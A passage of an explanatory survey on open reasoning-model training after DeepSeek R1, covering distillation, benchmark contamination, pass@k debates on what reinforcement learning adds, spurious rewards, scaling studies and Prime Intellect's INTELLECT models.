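Imitation helps most in the subjects that the examples cover. In the OpenThoughts experiments, training on 31,600 of R1's mathematics solutions raised the student's average on three mathematics tests from 46 to 65 percent. Its average on two science tests also rose, from 29 to 47 percent, but its average on three coding tests fell from 17 to 15 percent. Training on programming examples raised the coding average to 27 percent. Even the final model, trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 10.2 percent on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic fields, slightly below the 12.7 percent it scored before this training.

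The s1 model's results were similarly uneven. It beat o1-preview by 12 points on AIME when using the "Wait" technique but trailed it by nearly 14 on GPQA Diamond, so a claim that it "matches o1-preview" would be true only of mathematics.

LIMO is the main evidence on the other side. Its model improved from 48.0 to 66.7 percent on GPQA, and did better on several mathematics exams written in Chinese, although none of its training problems were in Chinese. Over ten benchmarks, it scored an average of 22.9 points higher than the original student, which is a large improvement. Ye and colleagues claim an improvement of 40.5 points, but that is relative to a model they had made worse by training it on NuminaMath solutions.

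In the same tests, the model trained on OpenThoughts-114K scored lower than the original student on GPQA and on two of the Chinese exams. The LIMO team also measured a far lower AIME score for this model than its developers did, so the decline may be partly due to how the team trained or tested the model.

The teacher sets another limit. No student in the table reached R1's 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, and Guha and colleagues leave open whether students would level off near their teacher's ability or pass it as datasets grow. The method also requires someone to build the teacher and let others see its reasoning. Guha and colleagues say this work was possible because Gemini, QwQ and R1 showed long chains of thought. OpenAI hid its models' reasoning, which was an obstacle, though Huang and colleagues had partly got around it. Whether others have copied closed models on a large scale is disputed.

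### Overlap with the tests

High scores would mean less if the student models had been trained on the test questions. The Light-R1 team found parts of the MATH-500 test in open training sets, including OpenThoughts, Bespoke-Stratos and Open-R1's dataset. Later sets that reuse these can contain the same questions.

Zhang and colleagues found a proper check for overlap between training and test questions only in the Light-R1 and LIMO reports. That assessment is a little too harsh, since Muennighoff and colleagues also removed questions that shared eight words in a row with a test question, and the OpenThoughts team later screened its data for questions similar to those in the tests. Paraphrases can still get through these filters, as they can through DeepSeek's own.

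The AIME 2025 contest took place in February 2025, after many of the source collections had appeared, and most student models scored lower on it than on the 2024 exam. Light-R1's score fell from 73.0 to 64.3 percent, LIMO's from 57.1 to 44.5, and the 32-billion-parameter OpenThoughts-114K model's from 68.0 to 49.3. But the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no distillation, also fell, from 15.0 to 8.0, so the newer exam was probably harder. The student models' 2025 scores are still far above their scores before training. Overlap between training and test questions may have inflated some results, particularly on MATH-500, but it can't explain most of the improvement.

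### What R1's release did to the cost of reasoning

Before R1, a group that wanted its own strong reasoning model had to work out a reinforcement learning recipe or settle for a weaker teacher. Afterwards, it could download R1 and train a model on its outputs. The s1 team soon had R1 write new solutions to its 1,000 questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the resulting s1.1 models as trained on these solutions instead of Gemini's. The share of correct solutions rose from 53.6 percent with Gemini to 63.0 percent with R1.

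Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning took far less compute than reinforcement learning. The Hong Kong group spent roughly 2,300 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reached 27.2 percent on AIME 2024. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same family and size in 7 GPU-hours, about $14 at DeepSeek's rental price, and reached 50.0 percent. That excludes the cost of the 59,000 teacher solutions they selected from, but the team published its data, so other groups don't have to pay for those solutions again.

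Later projects saved money in the same way. OpenThoughts2-1M took about 600,000 of its million examples from Hugging Face's OpenR1-Math, which had itself used questions from NuminaMath and solutions from R1. Developers can't withdraw downloaded weights or datasets the way they can withdraw access to a paid service, so DeepSeek's release of R1 permanently lowered the cost of reasoning models, up to roughly R1's level in the subjects where its solutions were good. To go much further, a group needed a better teacher or its own reinforcement learning.

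## Controlled experiments on what reinforcement learning adds

Outside groups repeated the reinforcement learning step and found that it raised scores. The training may have given the models new abilities, or it may have made them use what they had learned in pretraining more reliably. Which explanation is right determines which input is scarce. If reinforcement learning creates ability, a group with an ordinary base model, a good checking program and enough processors can keep improving its model. If it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model sets the limit, and groups that can't afford pretraining depend on others to release a good one.

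Accuracy on single attempts can't settle this. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2 percent of its tries. Its pass@1 on that problem is 2 percent, but its pass@256 is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{256} = 0.994,$$

or 99.4 percent. If training lifts the success rate to 60 percent, pass@1 rises by 58 points and pass@256 by less than one. The model can't do anything it couldn't do before, although it is far more useful, since few users would sift through 256 answers.

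Experimenters can also mistake an improvement in an existing ability for a new ability. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 tries has a pass@256 of only 2.5 percent, so it will usually look unsolvable. If training raises the success rate to 50 percent, the ability looks new even though the base model could already solve the problem on rare occasions. The abilities a base model appears to have therefore depend on how many attempts the experimenter allows.

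### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images, at values of k up to 1,024. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University, used public models where it could, including the Hong Kong group's Qwen and Llama models and DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model. It used the same prompts and sampling settings for both models in each pair.

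The trained models scored higher when k was small. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, DAPO's model and one trained with Dr. GRPO led their base models by nearly 30 points at small k, but the base models overtook them too as k grew.

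The trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had not. Given enough attempts, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on those problems, on 821 other Omni-MATH problems, and on MATH-500. All scores are percentages.

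| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Most of the useful learning happened in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely fell. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4 points. The later steps look like overfitting to a small problem set, so they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning must narrow what a model can solve.

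Changing the algorithm made little difference. Across six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, pass@1 on the new problems ranged from 23.8 to 28.1 percent and pass@256 from 67.0 to 69.7. Even the best pass@1 was 41 points below the base model's pass@256, so better training could raise pass@1 considerably without adding any new ability. The team also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, but it still trailed the base model at large k. The loss of variety therefore explains only part of the narrowing.

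Lucky guesses are a serious problem for these comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 64 percent of the time. The team removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves looked much the same. It also read the working behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The model had answered seven of these correctly. Five had at least one sound solution, one had none, and one was ambiguous. Guessing is less of a problem for the programming results because a program has to pass a set of tests.

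The evidence that all of the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model is weaker. For two AIME problems, the team measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, which was about the same as for its own more typical answers. But this measure averages over every token, so in a 1,000-token solution, a single decisive step that the base model gave a one-in-a-thousand chance would change the average by less than 1 percent.

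By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled copy of R1 scored well above its base model at every k. This fits the view that imitation can teach a student model solutions it would not have found itself. It isn't a controlled comparison of methods, though, because the copy had learned from about 800,000 examples.

The results also do not cover every model or a long training run. Zeng and colleagues had found that training raised Mistral-Small-24B's score at every k up to 128, and Yue's team did not test that model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a far larger base model for 10,400 steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would eventually beat its base model.

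### Tasks just beyond the base model's reach

There is a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how GRPO changes the share $p$ of wrong answers to one question. With $\eta$ as the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, they get

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

$J$ measures the checking program's accuracy as the share of correct answers it rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. A perfect checker has $J = 1$, and one that rewards answers at random has $J = 0$. When every answer is wrong, $p = 1$ and the right-hand side is zero, so training makes no progress. Rad and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to produce solutions it sometimes finds, but can't create solutions that start with zero probability.

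The equation treats each question separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on problems that a model sometimes solves could enable it to solve harder ones. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for longer and on more kinds of task, is evidence that this happens. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites its gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models are weak. But ProRL differed from Yue's experiments in both training length and choice of tasks, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

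Zhang, Neubig and Yue, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed an experiment that could separate such causes. They pretrained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew everything in its training data. They set each problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and pretraining covered 2 to 10. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

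On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found for ordinary mathematics. On harder problems, the outcome depended on the training set. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too difficult did not produce these gains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the productive range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence".

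Reinforcement learning still depended on what the base model had learned in pretraining. In another experiment, the team changed the subject of the word problems, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up none or only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning didn't carry the model's skills over to it. When the new setting made up 1 percent, the skills did carry over, even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting were all of the simplest kind, with two operations.

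The team also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers continue next-token training on narrower, better-chosen text. With total compute fixed, dividing it between mid-training and reinforcement learning worked better than using it all for reinforcement learning, by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems. A small amount of reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems benefited from more.

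These results plausibly reconcile the two sides. Pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics and programming, so the base model can already solve most test problems in those fields within a few hundred attempts, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to add. Unfamiliar puzzles leave more room. But the model in these experiments was thousands of times smaller than R1, and all its problems were chains of arithmetic. It learned to combine known operations into longer chains, which may not resemble what a large model needs for a new kind of proof.

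### Rewards that carry no information

If reinforcement learning teaches a model which answers are right, wrong rewards should spoil the training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which many of the replication projects had used. They kept the problems and settings of a standard GRPO run and changed only the reward. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

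| Which answers earned a reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| Answers matching a plausible but wrong label | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer written inside a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Random rewards thus produced nearly three quarters of the normal gain on MATH-500, even though they have $J = 0$ in Rad's equation, which predicts no systematic change. On Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, random and wrong rewards mostly left scores flat or lowered them. The effect also shrank on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models. There the faulty rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

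Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Before training, 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers contained code, and these were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. After training with any of the faulty rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90 percent or more.

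The habit of using code can't be the whole explanation. If every answer had used code and the accuracy of answers with code had stayed the same, the score would have risen from 49.4 to 60.9 percent, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because of GRPO's clip. Random rewards push a token's probability up about as often as down. Once the probability leaves the permitted range, the clip blocks pushes that would take it further out but allows those that bring it back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that a token that is already very likely can fall below the lower limit, where the clip allows only upward pushes, but can't reach the upper one, as DAPO's developers had also noticed. Over many updates, this imbalance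 favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes a competing study that found the clip's bias too small to matter. That study also reported gains on models outside the Qwen family, and attributed the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output. The experiments differ in prompts, clip settings and models, and *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

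### Memorised questions and weak starting scores

Wu and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave several models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly without being shown the full question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Qwen also completed 20 percent of the AIME 2024 problems word for word, but none of those from AIME 2025 or another recent test.

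This is strong evidence of contamination. To test whether it explained the strange gains, Wu's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model can have memorised. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best score it had achieved in 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model's performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that faulty rewards shift Qwen towards recalling memorised answers.

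Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at only 49.4 percent, although a model that has memorised answers should be able to give them before any further training. The prompt seems to be a large part of the reason. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a question, sharply lowered the base model's score. Without it, the base model did about as well as the trained model. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore came from undoing the template's effect.

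Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, also measured a higher score for the same base model on MATH-500, 64.3 percent, after choosing good settings for each model. Against that starting point, Shao's 29.1-point gain from correct rewards would shrink to about 14 points, and the 21.4-point gain from random rewards to between 6 and 7. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least outperform the untrained model when the latter is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

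Contamination doesn't account for all the gains from correct rewards. In Hochlehnert's tests, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO raised its score from 17.3 to 34.4 percent on Minerva, where Wu's team had found almost no memorised questions. On AIME, the same training raised the score from 20.7 to 28.0 percent on the 2024 exam but only from 8.7 to 8.8 percent on the 2025 exam, so the 2024 result alone would overstate the benefit of training.

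### How much of a gain is noise

Hochlehnert and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen and the University of Cambridge, also measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. The standard deviation of pass@1 ranged from 5 to 15 points and was largest on the exams with the fewest questions. Running the same test on different hardware changed AIME scores by up to 8 points.

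They then retested published models under uniform conditions, averaging ten runs on the small exams. Most of the models that other groups had trained from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter copy of R1 did not beat that copy by a meaningful margin. DeepScaleR was the exception. It scored 37.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 for the copy, although its developers had reported 43.1. The Dr. GRPO model scored 28.0 percent, compared with 43.3 in its developers' own test.

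Reinforcement learning from base models held up better. The Hong Kong group's Qwen2.5-7B model rose from 3.3 to 14.0 percent on AIME 2024. Open-Reasoner-Zero's model of the same size reached 19.7 percent and beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on five of the six tests. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning did better still, and its gains carried over to AIME 2025. The best such model scored 53.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 41.0 percent on AIME 2025.

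The same team found no consistent loss of variety after training, but it tested only up to k = 10, where most of Yue's curves had not yet crossed. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 fell from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10, while the lead of s1.1-7B, which learned by imitation, grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points. That is what one would expect if reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more dependable and imitation supplies new ones.

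### What has to be there before training

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), mostly at Stanford University, asked why Qwen models improve so much more than Llama models with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the number game used for TinyZero. Both models began with low scores, but after 250 steps of the same training, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

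The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written using these habits. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

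Solutions that showed the four habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Chains of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text did not work as well, and left Llama at 30 to 35 percent. So neither extra length nor knowing the answers explains the benefit. Continuing Llama's pretraining on ordinary mathematical web text, selected and rewritten to bring out the four habits, produced a similar improvement.

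The experiment by Gandhi and colleagues is one of the few here that changed the suspected cause instead of comparing models that differ in many ways, though it covers only one game and two small models. It shows that a developer can supply the missing ingredient with little effort, but in the quickest version the researchers took it from Claude, a stronger closed model.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied the same reinforcement learning to saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining and mid-training. Before reinforcement learning, two of the copies scored 3.5 percent on generated arithmetic problems. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other 55 percent. A base model's test score can therefore be a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning will improve the model.

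Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. After mid-training began, some runs also made large gains with random rewards. Memorised answers can't explain those gains because the problems were freshly generated. Wu's account of the Qwen results is therefore at best incomplete.

Mao and colleagues also trained two copies of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy gained more whichever of the two had written the answers. With answers written by the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must come from the model being trained rather than the quality of the answers.

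One headline gain, from 13.5 to 80.0 percent for the later copy, came from the best of 16 runs, and the average gain across those runs was 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, information that the random rewards were meant to exclude. A control makes the effect itself more credible. The team replaced the questions with random tokens and ran 32 trials with a mathematics instruction and 32 without. The best run with the instruction rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent, while every score without it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

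### Reinforcement learning after good demonstrations

Most developers use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and their reports rarely separate the effects of the two. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated them in a run that cost $5.44 in rented computing, or $8.69 including a pilot. They generated 1,877 tasks in which a model diagnoses a faulty AI training job, and a program graded each answer, allowing partial credit. They fixed their main comparisons in writing before the full run.

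The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the scores below are average grades out of 100.

| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with unfamiliar wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| 60 steps of GRPO | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,200 demonstrations | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then 60 steps of GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Fine-tuning on demonstrations added more than 50 points. GRPO afterwards added 0.22 points on the main group of hard tasks, with a 95 percent interval that includes zero, and 0.33 on the unfamiliar ones, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Sagtani and Garg suggest that GRPO added so little because the fine-tuned model tended to make the same mistake every time. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks where it still lost marks, three attempts earned identical grades, which would leave GRPO no difference in grades to learn from.

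The result is weak evidence about large runs. The team trained one model with one seed for sixty steps at a low learning rate, which is very little training. The demonstrations were also perfect because the task generator produced them. When nobody can write good demonstrations, training on them is a weaker alternative to reinforcement learning.

### Where the studies agree and what would separate the two views

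None of these experiments supports the idea that reinforcement learning builds reasoning from nothing. Even Zhang, Neubig and Yue, who found the clearest new ability, needed a base model that already knew the individual operations and sometimes solved the training problems. Training can still be useful without adding a new ability, since raising a model's success rate from 2 to 60 percent can make it practical to use. The experiments also all indicate that results on Qwen models and old mathematics tests need to be confirmed on other models and tests.

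The remaining dispute is about how far a model can go by combining what it has already learned. A decisive experiment would start from a large, fully open base model, so that researchers could search its training text for the test problems. It would use newly generated tasks of graded difficulty, check every reasoning step, and give the base model a good prompt. Reinforcement learning would run for thousands of training steps with several random seeds, alongside a control that used the same computing power for more mid-training. The base model should catch up as the number of attempts per problem grows into the thousands if reinforcement learning only draws out existing ability. If it creates new ability, the gap should stay open and widen as training moves on to harder problems.

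The evidence so far suggests that the scarcer input for the small groups of 2025 was a well-prepared base model, which Alibaba supplied for free. An outside group with a poorly prepared model could fix some of the model's weaknesses with a few well-chosen examples or more mid-training, at far less cost than pretraining a new one. But experiments of 60 or 450 steps can't show whether a laboratory that spent much more on reinforcement learning would depend less on its starting model.

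## Scaling studies and complete open pipelines

Most of the 2025 replications were small compared with the runs at leading laboratories. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek spent about 100,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. A run ten times the size of R1-Zero's would take about a million GPU-hours, or $2 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Few outsiders could afford many failed attempts at that size, so they need to know whether small runs predict what will work in large ones.

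### Predicting a long run from a short one

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and kept 1,000 problems aside. Every 100 training steps, they sampled 16 answers to each of those problems and recorded the share of correct ones, or pass rate. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off:

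$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. The ceiling $A$ is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited training. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve.

For the standard version of the team's recipe, ScaleRL, the fitted values were $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$. Suppose the model starts with a pass rate of 0.30, which leaves 0.31 to gain. After 8,000 GPU-hours the formula gives

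$$R(8{,}000) = 0.30 + \frac{0.31}{1 + (2{,}542/8{,}000)^{1.92}} = 0.30 + 0.31 \times 0.90 = 0.58.$$

Doubling the compute to 16,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate only to 0.60, and further training adds almost nothing.

The main test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and predicted the rest, and the run stayed close to the prediction. Based on three repeats of a smaller run, the error on the estimated ceiling was about 0.02. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the first half of the main run, meaning that the model would eventually answer everything correctly. The run actually levelled off near 0.65.

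This is good evidence that a stable run is predictable, but a researcher still has to complete the first half of the run, and the curve only describes problems similar to the training problems. Scores on AIME 2024 also rose steadily with compute, but the team did not try to predict scores on other kinds of test.

### Settings that look better in small runs

A small group usually compares methods in short runs and keeps the one that performs best. ScaleRL's fitted values show how this can lead to the wrong choice. The table compares results calculated from the formula for two batch sizes (the number of answers per update), again assuming a starting pass rate of 0.30.

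| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 (ceiling 0.610) | Batch size 2,048 (ceiling 0.645) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The larger batch overtakes the smaller one only at a little under 40,000 GPU-hours. A group that stopped at 16,000 would choose the smaller batch, even though it does worse in a long enough run. Longer answers have a similar effect. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint.

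Whole recipes also differed in their ceilings, with ScaleRL's higher than those of GRPO, DAPO and the recipes behind two other reasoning models, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit. The Meta team used its own versions of the other recipes, for instance replacing DAPO's dynamic sampling with a larger batch, so the results don't exactly measure what the original developers built.

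One of the largest improvements came from fixing a rounding error. Large training systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to update the model. Both hold the same parameters, but they round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO's update depends on the ratio of two such probabilities, which small errors can distort. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, where it computes token probabilities, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

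The Chinese company MiniMax had already identified this fault and the remedy in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the paper on its open-weight model. ScaleRL also uses MiniMax's update rule, CISPO. Unlike the clip in GRPO and DAPO, CISPO limits a token's weight without excluding the token from the update.

How much any single fix matters depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, nearly all versions ended up with about the same ceiling. Removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt a larger one. Going back to DAPO's update rule mainly slowed learning. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 came from adding the precision fix to a weaker recipe, so a group shouldn't expect the same gain from adding it to a good one.

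The choice of model made a bigger difference than most settings. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, had a fitted ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Even after 100,000 GPU-hours, the starting model limited the result, as it had in the much shorter experiments.

### Dividing a sampling budget

Given a fixed budget, a developer also has to decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H200 processors to study this with three models from the Qwen and Llama families. They measured compute by the number of sampled answers,

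$$C = B_p \times n \times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in each batch, $n$ the number of answers per problem and $M$ the number of updates. (These symbols are separate from those in the S-curve.) With 32 problems per batch, a budget of 1,048,576 answers pays for 2,048 updates with 16 answers per problem, or for only 64 updates with 512 answers per problem.

The best number of answers per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. In one series of runs, 512 answers remained the best choice even when the team tried 2,048. Using fewer answers per problem improved results faster at first, but the gains stopped sooner. The number of problems per batch mattered much less within a moderate range.

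Sampling more answers per problem helped for different reasons on easy and hard problems. On problems the starting model solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, the extra answers mainly made the model more reliable. On problems it solved at most about 6 percent of the time, they helped it find rare correct solutions. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6 percent chance of including a correct one, and a group of 512 has a 40 percent chance. This fits the earlier experiments on pass@k, in which reinforcement learning mostly improved skills the model already had but could also help it solve more problems at the edge of its ability.

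Khatri and colleagues found that changing the number of answers per problem had almost no effect, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed. This is compatible with the benefit that Cheng and colleagues saw over a much wider range. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the best number depends on the model, the problems and the size of the dataset, so a group can copy the general rule but has to find the best number for its own setup.

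### Why copying a recipe costs less than finding it

The Meta team used 400,000 GPU-hours, about 2.7 times the 147,000 that DeepSeek stated for R1. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per hour, they would cost $800,000, compared with $294,000 for R1. The real gap is larger because the team used NVIDIA's GB200 processors, which are newer and faster than DeepSeek's H800s. The IsoCompute experiments would add another $240,000. Most of this research used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while R1 has 671 billion.

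DeepSeek's figure covers the final runs but not the failed experiments that led to them, while the Meta team's figure consists largely of experiments. The resulting settings fit in a few pages, and anyone can now use them to train an 8-billion-parameter model in 16,000 GPU-hours, 4 percent of what the study used. The Meta team had saved money in the same way, by building ScaleRL entirely from methods that others had published.

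Copying a recipe doesn't make the final run cheaper, however. A group that wants the result of a 100,000-hour run still has to pay for 100,000 hours, which costs at least $200,000. As runs grow, published recipes should continue to help companies with a few million dollars to spend, but they will help university groups less.

### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect, a US start-up, tried to get around the shortage of processors by using other people's machines. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that the company trained with the help of volunteers' computers around the world and released in May 2025. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement better than pretraining because each machine can generate answers without communicating with the others.

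A central cluster updated the model and sent each new version, 62 gigabytes of weights, to the volunteers' machines, which took 14 minutes on average. The machines generated answers and sent them back with a compact record of the model's internal calculations. Contributors could have cheated by running a model that needed less computing power, cutting answers short or choosing easy problems. The system therefore assigned the problems itself, checked how answers ended and recomputed a sample of the records, which took far less time than generating the answers. Because of the delays, the answers came from a version of the model at least two steps old. In tests on a small model, answers up to four steps old did not slow learning.

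The INTELLECT-2 run worked, but the model barely improved. Training started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and used 285,000 mathematics and coding tasks. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 percent, a gain of less than one problem, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 64.8 to 64.9. The run is evidence that scattered machines can do most of the computing, about four-fifths of it here, but not that they can produce a much better model.

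Prime Intellect went back to a single site for its next model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports two months of work on one cluster of 512 H200 processors, including trial runs. That is about 740,000 GPU-hours if the cluster ran continuously, or $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and fine-tuned it largely on reasoning written by a later version of R1 before reinforcement learning.

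Z.ai had made its own reasoning model from the same base, which allows an unusually direct comparison. All scores are percentages from Senghaas and colleagues' tests.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 88.0 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai, same base) | 82.0 | 61.5 | 73.3 |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai, larger) | 90.3 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.7 | 71.6 | 81.4 |

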